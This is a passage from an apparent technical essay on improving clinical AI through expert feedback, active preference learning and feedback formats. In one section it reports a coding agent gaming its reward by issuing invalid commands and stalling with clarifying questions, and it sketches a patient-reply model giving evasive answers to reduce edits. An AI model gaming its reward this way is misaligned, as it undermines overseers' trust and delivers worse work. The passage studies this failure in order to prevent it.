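Payment is a harder problem because clinicians may not notice how it influences them. Under fee-for-service, a referral to a cardiologist generates billable visits and spares the referring clinician some liability. A model trained on such referrals could learn to treat them as better medicine. Singh and colleagues argue that learning well from overrides requires payment that rewards good patient outcomes, and their own company's deployment is paid this way. But they also describe how an organization with this broad type of contract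 could train its clinicians to refer too rarely, so that the model stops flagging patients who need a cardiologist.

Clinicians seldom change their practice based on a patient's insurance, so data from one hospital can't separate the effect of payment from that of clinical judgment. Comparing hospitals with different contracts might separate the two effects if their clinicians have similar skills.

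### Models that learn to please their reviewers

Live training on users' choices is already routine in programming. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. In a simplified version of the method, the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets 0 if it suggests nothing. Making a suggestion therefore raises its expected score only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

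The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. That is an improvement in a code editor, where a missing suggestion does little harm. If a hospital used the same method with a threshold of 40%, the system would stop recommending the heart failure drug that only 30% of clinicians accept.

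*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company's coding agent also exploited gaps in its feedback. Training originally discarded attempts that contained an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. The engineers corrected the reward in both cases. In a live test, the improved agent's code was 2.28% more likely to remain in users' projects, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

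A model that drafts replies to patients could find a similar shortcut if training rewards it for needing few edits. A reply such as "Please call the clinic if you are concerned" leaves little to correct but may not answer the patient's question. Hospitals should therefore also judge drafts by a measure that training does not use, such as whether independent auditors think the reply dealt with the patient's problem.

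### When to ask for a one-tap reason

Clinicians can give a reason for an override with a single tap, which can distinguish kinds of override that look identical in the log. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician who manages 200 patients with chronic diseases might receive 400 to 600 recommendations a week. If the clinician overrides 200 of them and each tap takes 3 seconds, giving reasons takes 10 minutes a week. Filling in a form for 10 seconds on each of 500 recommendations would take 83 minutes, and Singh and colleagues consider even 10 seconds per recommendation intolerable.

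The tap is worth its cost when the answer would change what the hospital does and the record can't supply it. If a clinician halves a dose because of poor kidney function that is already in the chart, the software can work out the likely reason. If a clinician rejects a heart failure drug, "wrong for this patient" and "I would want help starting this" call for opposite responses. Five buttons are enough:

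- The chart is missing something
- Wrong for this patient
- Right, but not now
- Local rules prevent it
- I would want help with this

Clinicians should also be able to skip the question, since they may pick a reason at random if forced to answer. Showing the question after only a random fifth of overrides would reduce the time spent answering to 2 minutes a week. With 160 answers about one recommendation, the hospital would know the share of overrides made for each reason to within about 8 percentage points. Those answers could also help train the software to classify the overrides where the question wasn't shown.

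The reasons are useful only if clinicians give them honestly. Singh and colleagues also propose a dashboard that shows supervisors which clinicians have gaps in their skills. If "I would want help with this" will appear there, a clinician has a good reason to tap "wrong for this patient" instead, and the model would then learn that sound advice was bad. Hospitals should keep individual answers out of performance reviews and show supervisors only totals for groups large enough that nobody can identify an individual.

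## Selecting the comparisons that teach the model most

Corrections from daily work take experts almost no extra effort, but they cover only the cases that come up. To fill the gaps, a hospital can pay experts to make extra preference comparisons. Software can generate millions of pairs of draft replies, but the experts may have time to judge only a few thousand. Active preference learning is a way of choosing the pairs so that experts need to judge fewer of them.

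### A loop of five steps

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, describe the process as a loop. For draft replies to patients, it would work like this:

1. Generate several candidate replies to each message in a batch.
2. Predict the reward of each reply, with a margin of uncertainty.
3. Pick two replies to each message, using a selection rule.
4. Ask an expert which of the two is better.
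5. Retrain the reward model on all the answers so far, then start the next batch.

The margin of uncertainty usually comes from an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same answers from different starting points. The average of their scores is the prediction, and the spread gives the margin. The scores tend to be close together for replies like those experts have already judged and further apart for unfamiliar ones. An ensemble need not require much computation, since its members can be small networks that share one large language model.

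ActiveUltraFeedback collects feedback on one pair of responses for every message. Other methods also select which messages to collect feedback on. This matters when experts can cover only a small share of the messages.

### Uncertainty that more labels can remove

Suppose an ensemble predicts a 50% chance that experts will prefer reply A to reply B. Every model in it may predict about 50%, for example because the replies differ only in a backup instruction that some clinicians value and others consider a burden. Another clinician's answer would add one more vote to an even split. Or half the models may predict 5% and the other half 95%, because no expert has judged anything similar. One answer would then be strong evidence about which half is wrong.

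Statisticians call lasting uncertainty aleatoric and removable uncertainty epistemic. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, try to separate them by computing the entropy of each model's prediction, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is highest (0.693) when p is 50%. They discard a pair if the average entropy across the ensemble exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a prediction of 29% or 71%. This removes a pair if every model predicts 50% but keeps it if some models predict 5% and the others 95%.

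The filter improved results only slightly, but the experiment replaced people with a reward model that always gives the same answer to the same question, so there was no real disagreement to filter out. The filter may matter more with clinicians, but it could also discard useful questions early on, when every model may predict about 50% because none has learned anything yet.

### The main selection rules

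The choice of rule can completely change which question an expert sees. Suppose software has three pairs of replies and an expert has time for one:

- Wording: two replies about a flu shot that differ only in phrasing. The predicted reward gap is 0.1, plus or minus 0.1.
- Dizziness: one reply asks about a new drug, and the other suggests drinking more water. Experts have judged few similar cases, so the gap is 0.5, plus or minus 1.5.
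- Ignored question: one reply answers the patient, and the other does not. The gap is 3, plus or minus 0.5.

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these gaps into the chance that an expert will prefer the better-scoring reply.

| Pair | Plausible gap | Predicted chance | Plausible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.0 to 0.2 | 52% | 50% to 55% |
| Dizziness | −1.0 to 2.0 | 62% | 27% to 88% |
| Ignored question | 2.5 to 3.5 | 95% | 92% to 97% |

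Each rule below scores every pair and selects the highest-scoring pair for expert feedback. p is the predicted chance, p_low and p_high are the ends of its plausible range, and H is entropy in bits. The information gain calculation treats p_low and p_high as equally likely.

| Rule | Score | Wording | Dizziness | Ignored question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to even odds | p(1 − p) | 0.249 | 0.235 | 0.045 |
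| Widest interval | p_high − p_low | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Information gain | H(average p) − average H(p) | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.008 |
| Largest plausible gap | p_high | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

A rule that picks the pair closest to even odds would pick the wording pair, but the model can learn almost nothing from it. Picking the pair with the widest interval gives the dizziness pair. So does picking by information gain, which measures how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the rewards. Picking the pair with the largest plausible gap gives the ignored-question pair, even though the expert's answer is nearly certain. That choice is reasonable if the aim is to show the drafting model a clear contrast between a good reply and a bad one.

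D-optimal design, a method from the statistics of experiments, also takes earlier comparisons into account. It describes each reply by a list of numerical features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If z is the difference between two replies' features and p is the predicted probability that the expert prefers the first reply, comparing them adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to a matrix that measures how much information the comparisons provide about the weights. The method picks the pair that most increases the matrix's determinant, which most narrows the range of plausible weights.

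Suppose experts have judged 100 pairs that differ by one unit in length and 4 that differ by one unit in tone, all near even odds. The matrix entries are then 100 × 0.25 = 25 for length and 4 × 0.25 = 1 for tone. Another length pair would raise the determinant by 1% (25.25/25), while another tone pair would raise it by 25% (1.25/1), so the rule selects a tone pair.

Thompson sampling picks replies partly at random. It draws one plausible set of rewards and selects the reply that scores highest under it, so replies that might be excellent get a chance even if their average prediction is lower. For example, if one reply has a predicted reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3 and another has 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0, the second will win about 32% of the draws. In a common version, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*,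 draw the reward weights from a normal distribution:

θ_sampled ~ N(θ_estimated, β²V⁻¹)

V measures how much past comparisons have covered each feature, and β sets how widely to explore. Weights that few comparisons have tested vary most from draw to draw.

### Christiano and colleagues' early experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) brought preference comparisons to deep learning. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using 900 comparisons.

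Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they planned to show people, and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. To test this rule, they repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs, using software that answered according to the true reward. On some tasks, the rule led to worse performance than random choice. They called their measure of uncertainty a crude approximation and wrote that the ideal rule would estimate how valuable each answer would be.

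An ensemble of three models is probably too small for some measures of disagreement. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) has each model vote for one of the two clips in a pair and scores the pair by p(1 − p), where p is the share of votes for the first clip. With three models, the score is 0 if they all agree and 0.22 if they split two to one, so it cannot rank the pairs on which they split.

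Early results with ensembles of language models were also poor. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) found that selecting comparisons with an ensemble worked no better than selecting them at random. In a test with artificial data, the ensemble was only slightly more accurate where its members agreed. The members differed only in their final layer when training began, so they may have made many of the same errors.

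### ActiveUltraFeedback's comparison of nine rules

Melikidze and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, in which 30 open-weight language models each responded to about 60,000 general-purpose prompts. The researchers then used nine different rules to select a pair of responses for each prompt, which produced nine datasets. They used each dataset to fine-tune the same eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model.

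Four of the rules don't use predicted rewards:

- Random picks any two responses.
- UltraFeedback has a judge score four random responses, then pairs the best with one of the others.
- MaxMin has the judge score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst.
- DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model and assumes the large model's is better, so it needs no judge.

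Three rules come from research on dueling bandits, in which software learns from repeated comparisons which option is best. InfoMax picks the comparison with the widest interval. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) picks the best response under each of two random draws. MaxMinLCB picks a response that does well even under pessimistic assumptions and pairs it with its strongest rival.

The researchers designed the other two rules to find large gaps in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair of responses with the largest plausible gap. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) picks the best response under one random draw and the worst under another.

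The table shows how much training on each dataset improved the starting model, which had an average benchmark score of 0.506 and a reward-model score of 0.290. The benchmarks cover math (GSM8K), following instructions (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and general response quality as rated by an AI judge (AlpacaEval 2).

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Math | Instructions | Truthfulness | AlpacaEval 2 | Average | Reward model |
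|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset's pairs | – | +0.039 | +0.025 | +0.055 | +0.030 | +0.037 | +0.295 |
| Random | 2 | +0.024 | +0.028 | +0.056 | +0.077 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | +0.037 | −0.001 | +0.039 | +0.072 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | 30 | +0.022 | −0.016 | +0.150 | +0.289 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | +0.055 | +0.047 | +0.130 | +0.316 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
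| InfoMax | 2 | +0.011 | +0.019 | +0.018 | +0.020 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | +0.011 | +0.034 | +0.013 | +0.037 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +0.015 | +0.017 | +0.006 | +0.027 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.055 | +0.050 | +0.143 | +0.259 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.040 | +0.025 | +0.137 | +0.281 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 on the benchmarks and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

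For fine-tuning, all three bandit rules did worse than random selection. DTS and MaxMinLCB found good responses, but they often paired two strong ones, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from. DRTS and DeltaUCB improved the average score by more than twice as much as random selection did. But over half of their improvement came from AlpacaEval 2, so the gain partly reflects what AI judges rate highly.

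The paper's main claim is that the best rules match or beat earlier methods with one-sixth of the labeled data. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed models fine-tuned on 60,000 pairs from the random, UltraFeedback or bandit rules. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection. The saving also depended on the training method, since random selection did very well with two alternatives to DPO, though only with large datasets.

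An AI judge, rather than a person, judged all of these pairs. It scored each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average won. An AI judge does not get tired and applies the same standard to every pair, so it is unknown whether physicians could also skip five-sixths of their comparisons.

DeltaQwen had the highest average score for fine-tuning even though it used no judgments, so much of the benefit of large gaps may come from the contrast itself. Physicians would waste time confirming that a reply which answers the patient's question is better than one which ignores it. Their judgment matters more when two replies are otherwise excellent but one contains a wrong dose. A reward model might predict only a small gap between them, and a rule that selects large gaps would then exclude the pair.

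AERO gets both contrast and information by requesting feedback only on messages where its ensemble disagrees. For each other message, the ensemble itself labels the pair it is most confident about. These automatic labels train the drafting model but never the ensemble, because training the ensemble on its own labels would reinforce its mistakes. On three small models, AERO needed fewer than half as many feedback requests as training without selection and gave higher AlpacaEval 2 scores. Compared with the closest earlier method, it needed 30–40% fewer requests for similar or better scores.

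### How many labels are needed in theory

When two replies have nearly the same reward, it takes many expert answers to tell which is better. With a reward gap of 1, experts prefer the better reply 73% of the time, and about 10 answers are usually enough to identify it. With a gap of 0.1, they prefer it 52.5% of the time, and reaching the same confidence takes about 1,000 answers. The number of answers needed grows with 1/gap². A reward model needs fewer answers per pair because it also learns from similar pairs, but near-ties still take many.

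Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, use this to design a rule for training reward models. The aim is to predict correctly which reply wins in every pair, so a wide interval matters only if it includes zero. Their rule picks the pair with the highest value of:

margin of uncertainty − |predicted gap|

The wording pair scores 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, the dizziness pair 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, and the ignored question 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. A negative score means the plausible range excludes zero, so the model already predicts the winner confidently and needs no more answers about that pair.

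Zhao and Jun compare this rule with one that always picks the widest interval. Suppose there are d unrelated kinds of pair, so labels for one kind give no information about the others. One kind has a small gap ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. The widest-interval rule keeps returning to every kind until it has resolved the hardest, which takes a number of labels proportional to d/ε². The new rule drops the easy kinds early and needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With 100 kinds and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

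They also prove a lower bound on the number of labels any method needs to be reliably right about every pair. A more elaborate version of their method comes close to this bound in its main term, as long as no true gap is very large. The proof assumes that experts follow the Bradley-Terry model, that no two replies are exactly tied, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. To make the statistics valid, this version also repeats every question from its main phase at the end. Few hospitals would accept this repetition, which the simpler rule avoids.

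In a test with existing human judgments of chatbot responses, the simpler rule led to more accurate predictions of preferences than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled. Picking pairs close to even odds did poorly at first but nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun's formula combines the strengths of both because it favors pairs with a wide margin and a small predicted gap.

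Their advice to ask about near-ties differs from ActiveUltraFeedback's advice to look for large gaps because the two have different aims. A reward model has to rank close competitors, so uncertain pairs help it. DPO trains the drafting model directly, and that model learns more from clear contrasts. InfoMax's results fit this explanation, since it did about as well as random selection for reward models and much worse for fine-tuning.

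Theory also suggests that returns diminish. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, with their version of Thompson sampling, the total shortfall from the best possible behavior grows roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. Halving the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall per comparison therefore takes about four times as many comparisons.

### Ranking a fixed set with a tournament

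Sometimes a team only needs to rank a fixed list, such as 100 versions of the instructions for a drafting model. Comparing every pair once would take 4,950 judgments. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) adapts the Swiss system used in chess, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. The first round pairs items at random. Later rounds choose the pairs with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that one item beats the other. The tournament stops when no informative pairs remain.

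In simulations with 100 items, this took fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better, which the researchers describe as an 86% improvement in efficiency. Some of the difference may come from how each method calculates scores, since 17,500 comparisons would cover every possible pair more than three times.

The tournament needs several rounds, so experts have to be available repeatedly, whereas a team can prepare random pairs in advance. The tournament also ranks only the items that took part, while a reward model can score new ones.

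### When to ask during training

Experts' comparisons of old replies become less useful as the drafting model improves. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented such failures. The researchers requested comparisons most often at the beginning and halved the rate each time the total amount of training doubled.

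Another approach is to ask only when progress stops. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) had a simulated robot arm ask for a corrected action when its performance fell or had not improved for a while, with a minimum wait between questions. It learned to pick up a cube every time, using 13.2% of the maximum number of questions. Asking at every step gave the same result and used 26.6%. But asking at random did just as well with 12.6%. The researchers suggest that the task was so simple that most questions were equally helpful.

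These results suggest that a hospital would do better to ask experts a small batch of questions after each retraining than to run one large labeling project. Scheduled batches are also easier to staff than requests that arrive whenever training stalls.

### Cold starts and near-duplicates

A selection rule needs a reward model, and at the start there isn't a useful one. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested how many random questions to ask first in a simulated robot task. After 50, choosing later questions by ensemble disagreement gave a score of 41.6, compared with 34.2 for random selection. The advantage was smaller after 25 or 100, probably because 25 answers were too few to train a useful ensemble and 100 were enough to train a good reward model without selection. The right number for draft replies could be very different, but a hospital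 with thousands of past edits can use them to train its first reward model.

A batch of questions can also contain near-duplicates. If a reward model is uncertain about messages on one new drug, the 50 highest-scoring pairs may all concern that drug, although a few answers would settle most of them. Zhao and Jun simulated this problem with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones that all depended on the same feature. Choosing pairs close to even odds concentrated on the hard ones, left many easy pairs unresolved, and performed far worse than random selection.

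Software can avoid near-duplicates by updating the D-optimal matrix after each pick, before any expert answers. In the earlier example, the first question about tone raises the determinant by 25%, the second by 20% and the third by 17%, so questions on other topics soon become more valuable. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues build their batches this way, which also lets several people answer at once. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes another method, DUO, which selects pairs that are informative, different from one another and close to what the current system produces. A simple limit on the number of questions per topic may work nearly as well.

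### Confident errors

Like deferral, selection by uncertainty tends to miss confident errors, such as those shared by every model in the ensemble. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how damaging confident errors can be. The researchers trained language models on math problems, treating each model's own most common answer as correct. Performance improved at first and then collapsed, because training kept reinforcing wrong answers. Performance stayed stable when they removed the wrong answers from training.

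Wang and colleagues then gave the models correct answers to a limited number of problems. Corrections helped most on problems where the right answer would most change what the model learned. Choosing problems at random, or by how much the model's answers varied, did not prevent the collapse. Identifying the best problems to correct requires knowing the right answers in advance, so they trained a small classifier to predict which corrections would matter most. With correct answers for 20% of the problems, this consistently beat training on the model's own answers alone. The method suits math better than medicine, where an answer is often a matter of judgment.

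As with live outputs, hospitals can guard against the ensemble's confident errors by choosing some pairs at random. Suppose the ensemble is confidently wrong about 2% of pairs. If 200 of the 1,000 pairs sent to experts are random, about four of those 200 will be ones the ensemble gets confidently wrong, and the chance of including at least one is 98%. The random pairs also provide a fair test of the reward model.

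### Hard questions tire experts

Studies of selection rules usually count labels, not experts' time. Pairs close to even odds often contain two good replies that differ subtly, so they probably take longer to judge than an obvious pair. Suppose random selection needs 1,000 comparisons at 4 minutes each, or 67 hours, and a selection rule needs 600 at 8 minutes each. The rule would reduce the number of labels by 40% but increase the experts' time to 80 hours.

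A better rule would divide each pair's score by its expected review time, estimated from past reviews of pairs with similar length and topic. Mixing in easier pairs may also help experts stay attentive. Christiano and colleagues let people say that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. Physicians with the same options could skip a comparison they could not make instead of guessing.

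### Selection compared with random questions

Random selection is a strong baseline because it covers many kinds of cases and doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model. *LEMUR* (2026), a study of learning from several teachers with different preferences, found only a modest benefit from choosing the most uncertain pairs out of a pool ten times larger than the number needed. Randomly chosen questions achieved most of the possible performance. Results depended much more on how much behavior each question covered than on which clips the software chose.

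The best evidence that targeting itself can help comes from AERO. In one test, Singhal and colleagues compared targeting disagreement with choosing messages at random, keeping the share of questions and everything else the same. Targeting disagreement did better in all three repetitions. Erskine and colleagues also report faster learning in most of their tasks when trainers commented on the most uncertain actions. One task was controlling blood glucose in simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, though the trainers were simulated too.

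None of these comparisons of selection rules measured how many hours physicians would save. Selection is most likely to help when labels are scarce, cases vary widely, and the ensemble's disagreement predicts its errors. A hospital can check all three with labels it already has.

### Testing a rule on old labels

A team can replay past comparisons as if experts were answering them now. Zhao and Jun tested their rule this way, in batches of 50 and with 50 different random splits of the data. With 3,000 old comparisons, a hospital could do the following:

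1. Set aside 1,000 comparisons at random as a test set, keeping all comparisons about one patient on the same side of the split.
2. Hide the answers to the other 2,000, then reveal the same 100 random answers to every rule.
3. Let each rule request 50 more answers at a time, and retrain its reward model after each batch.
4. After each batch, measure accuracy on the test set, and record both the number of answers and the minutes experts originally spent on them.
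5. Repeat with different random splits, and always include random selection as one of the rules.

Before the full replay, the team should check whether the ensemble is more accurate on pairs where its members agree than on pairs where they disagree. If the difference is small, as in the 2022 study of language reward models, rules based on disagreement are unlikely to help.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a further control, because pairs with high disagreement may also have unusually low predicted scores, and a rule that selects them may help only because it finds poor replies. The control group consists of prompts with similar initial scores, chosen without regard to disagreement. If the rule does no better than this group, the team can use the scores instead of running an ensemble.

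If the hospital wants better drafts as well as a better reward model, it should also train the drafting model on the comparisons each rule selects, because ActiveUltraFeedback shows that a rule can select adequate data for one model and poor data for the other. Independent reviewers should then compare a small sample of the resulting drafts without knowing which rule produced them.

A replay can use only pairs that experts have already judged, and the replies in those pairs may come from a weaker drafting model. A rule that does well in a replay should therefore go through a short live trial, in which software chooses half of the experts' questions by the rule and half at random. If the rule doesn't clearly save expert minutes, random selection is the better choice, because it is simpler and the experts' answers to randomly chosen questions also measure how well the model performs overall.

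## Choosing what to ask and how many experts to ask

After software selects a case, the hospital must decide what to ask an expert and whether one expert's answer is enough. An expert who has read a draft reply can approve it, rate it, compare it with another draft, mark its bad passages, correct it or explain what is wrong with it. Most measurements of these options come from people without medical training, often doing short tasks. These measurements are a better guide to how the options differ than to how long a physician would take.

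### Information per minute of expert time

The number of possible answers limits how much one answer can teach. If there are n possible answers, the limit is log₂ n bits. A yes or no gives at most 1 bit, a five-point rating at most 2.3 bits, and a ranking of four replies, which has 24 possible orders, at most 4.6 bits. Predictable answers give less. To compare formats fairly, a team should divide the information by all the time the expert spends:

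information per minute = bits gained / minutes spent reading, deciding and answering

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, applied this idea to the simple task of teaching a model which words people consider positive or negative. They timed 83 volunteers picking a word from a list and 63 ranking a list, all recruited online. They then simulated the learning with answers drawn from existing ratings. The last column of the table is their time per question multiplied by their number of questions.

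| Question | Most it can teach | Time per question | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 bit | 4.4 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it | 3 bits | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 6.9 bits | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed 85% fewer questions than labeling but took only about 42% less time, and it was no faster than picking one word. Counting only the questions would therefore have overstated the benefit of ranking.

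The best format also depends on how quickly people answer. Using measured response times, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated that ranking ten words would teach the model the most per second. When they assumed different times, the best question was a choice between two words, so a hospital has to time its own experts. Ranking ten words is feasible because people can read each one at a glance, but few physicians could keep ten discharge summaries in mind.

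### When comparisons are faster than ratings

Choosing the better of two items seems easier than scoring one. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026), five lay participants took 10.7 seconds on average to compare two paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one. However, they rated each painting for both beauty and liking, so part of the difference may come from answering two questions.

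A comparison also gives less information than a rating, so each item needs several comparisons. Bethi and colleagues estimate that collecting five ratings for each of 1,000 paintings would take 38 hours. Five comparisons per painting would take 15 hours, but ten would take 30, only 21% less than the ratings.

Comparing image captions was only slightly faster than rating them. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people answer ten questions in each format. Participants took an average of 10.2 seconds to rate how well a caption fitted its image and 9.5 seconds to choose the better of two captions for the same image. Half of them were slower at choosing than at rating. Minni and colleagues attribute the small difference to the extra reading that a comparison requires.

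This problem grows with the length of the text. Suppose an expert needs s seconds to read the patient's message and record, and r seconds to read each draft reply. Then:

time for a rating = s + r + time to decide on a score

time for a comparison = s + 2r + time to choose

The comparison is faster only if choosing takes at least r seconds less than scoring, where r is the time needed to read one reply. At 240 words a minute, a 100-word reply takes 25 seconds to read, so choosing would have to be at least 25 seconds quicker than scoring, which is plausible for a difficult judgment but not for a routine one. For a 1,000-word discharge summary, choosing would have to be more than four minutes quicker.

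Long reading times also make detailed questions more worthwhile. If an expert reads for 60 seconds, and a yes-or-no answer takes 5 seconds while a five-point rating takes 10, asking for the rating adds 8% to the total time but can provide more than twice the information. An expert who has already read two replies to compare them can also say, in a few more seconds, whether each is safe to send, which the comparison alone doesn't show.

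Comparisons may still be worth the extra reading if they are more consistent, but the evidence is mixed. In the caption study, agreement between participants, measured by kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.69 for ratings converted into comparisons, 0.78 for direct comparisons of captions for the same image, and 0.85 for direct comparisons across images. The pairs across images were easier to judge because they differed more in quality. With paintings, agreement was often lower for comparisons than for ratings.

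### Marking passages in long texts

The best evidence for requesting more feedback from someone who has already read a long text comes from *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025). Four annotators, whom the paper does not describe as experts, read pairs of long answers to difficult questions about documents such as news articles and research papers. They chose the better answer, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons from a list. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for the choice alone. The detailed feedback added only 9% to the time, probably because annotators spent most of it reading and thinking about the answers.

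The annotators disliked an average of 4.7 passages per answer. A language model then rewrote each answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each fix produced a training pair, with the new version preferred to the old one. Including the original comparison, two answers therefore yield 1 + 4.7 + 4.7 = 10.4 pairs. This is one pair per 44 seconds instead of one per 419 seconds.

Training on these pairs worked better than training on plain comparisons. When people judged the two models' answers, the model trained on plain comparisons scored 1465 on the Elo scale used in chess. The model trained on these pairs scored 1634, which means people would prefer its answers about 73% of the time. The test was small, and the true gap could be anywhere from 4 to 247 points.

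But the larger number of pairs explains little of this gain. A model trained on one pair per answer, the original and the fully rewritten version, scored 1612, and the gap from 1634 could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on a version with its faults repaired. CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs. They also found that DPO could fail badly on pairs that differ by only a few words, so they used a related method designed for similar texts.

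The model that made the mistake also writes the repair, which would matter in a hospital. If a physician marks a wrong dose without giving the right one, the new version may contain another wrong dose. Marking is better suited to faults the model can fix from the patient's record, such as an irrelevant paragraph or a cold tone. For doses and diagnoses, the physician should type the correct value, and someone should check a sample of the rewritten replies.

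The hospital also shouldn't treat unmarked text as approved. When all four annotators reviewed the same 100 items, they showed almost no agreement on which exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that this need not mean the annotators held opposing views, because nobody had asked them to find every fault.

Clinicians might get most of the benefit by marking only the worst passage or two in a single draft, without reading a second. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest testing such shortcuts. They could save far more time than the difference between 455 and 419 seconds.

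### Corrections and reasons

A correction shows where the error is and gives the right content, but it takes more effort than marking the error. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback...*, compared four methods of checking AI descriptions of short video clips. The analysis covered 136 participants with a median age of 20, who took part for extra credit. Each used one method to check up to 100 clips in 30 minutes.

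Answering yes or no was fastest, followed by selecting the incorrect words. Correcting those words and writing free text were slowest. Free text had the highest average quality score, though the scoring gave credit for adding correct details, which some other formats did not allow. In the last quarter of the session, participants wrote free text faster, and its score fell below those for selecting and correcting words. Free text seems especially vulnerable to the fatigue that affects other labeling, so a team that wants written feedback should ask for it in short sessions.

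The study also reports that models trained with free text or corrections were the most accurate, while yes-or-no answers gave solid results for much less effort. This is weak evidence about learning because the test set had only ten clips and the models received people's feedback along with each description they had to judge.

Explaining a judgment takes even longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 32 professional data annotators to compare chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, with the option of calling them equal. The annotators then watched a replay of their own work and explained each decision aloud. On average, a decision took 56 to 57 seconds and an explanation took 275 to 309 seconds, about five times as long. A one-sentence reason without a replay would presumably take much less time.

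He and colleagues used the explanations to help language models predict how each annotator would judge new replies. Predictions based on an annotator's past decisions were 48.9% accurate for harmlessness and 50.1% for helpfulness. Adding the explanations raised these figures to 50.5% and 53.7%, a small gain for five times the effort. Accuracy hardly improved beyond four examples per prompt. A hospital could therefore collect reasons for a few varied cases per expert, or for cases on which experts disagree, and only decisions for the rest. It could also turn the reasons into a reusable rubric.

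### What response time reveals, and how interruptions spoil it

Software can record how long an expert takes to choose, which provides extra information without asking the expert more questions. People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this tendency to estimate the strength of a preference as well as its direction.

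The method relies on a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick choices. It treats a decision as evidence that builds up over time, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a limit of +a for option A or −a for option B. The stronger the preference u, the faster the evidence drifts toward the preferred option. The model gives these results:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2au))

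average decision time = (a / u) × tanh(au)

The first line is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward gap of 2au. The tanh in the second line is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The table uses a = 1 and gives decision times relative to the time a person takes when they have no preference.

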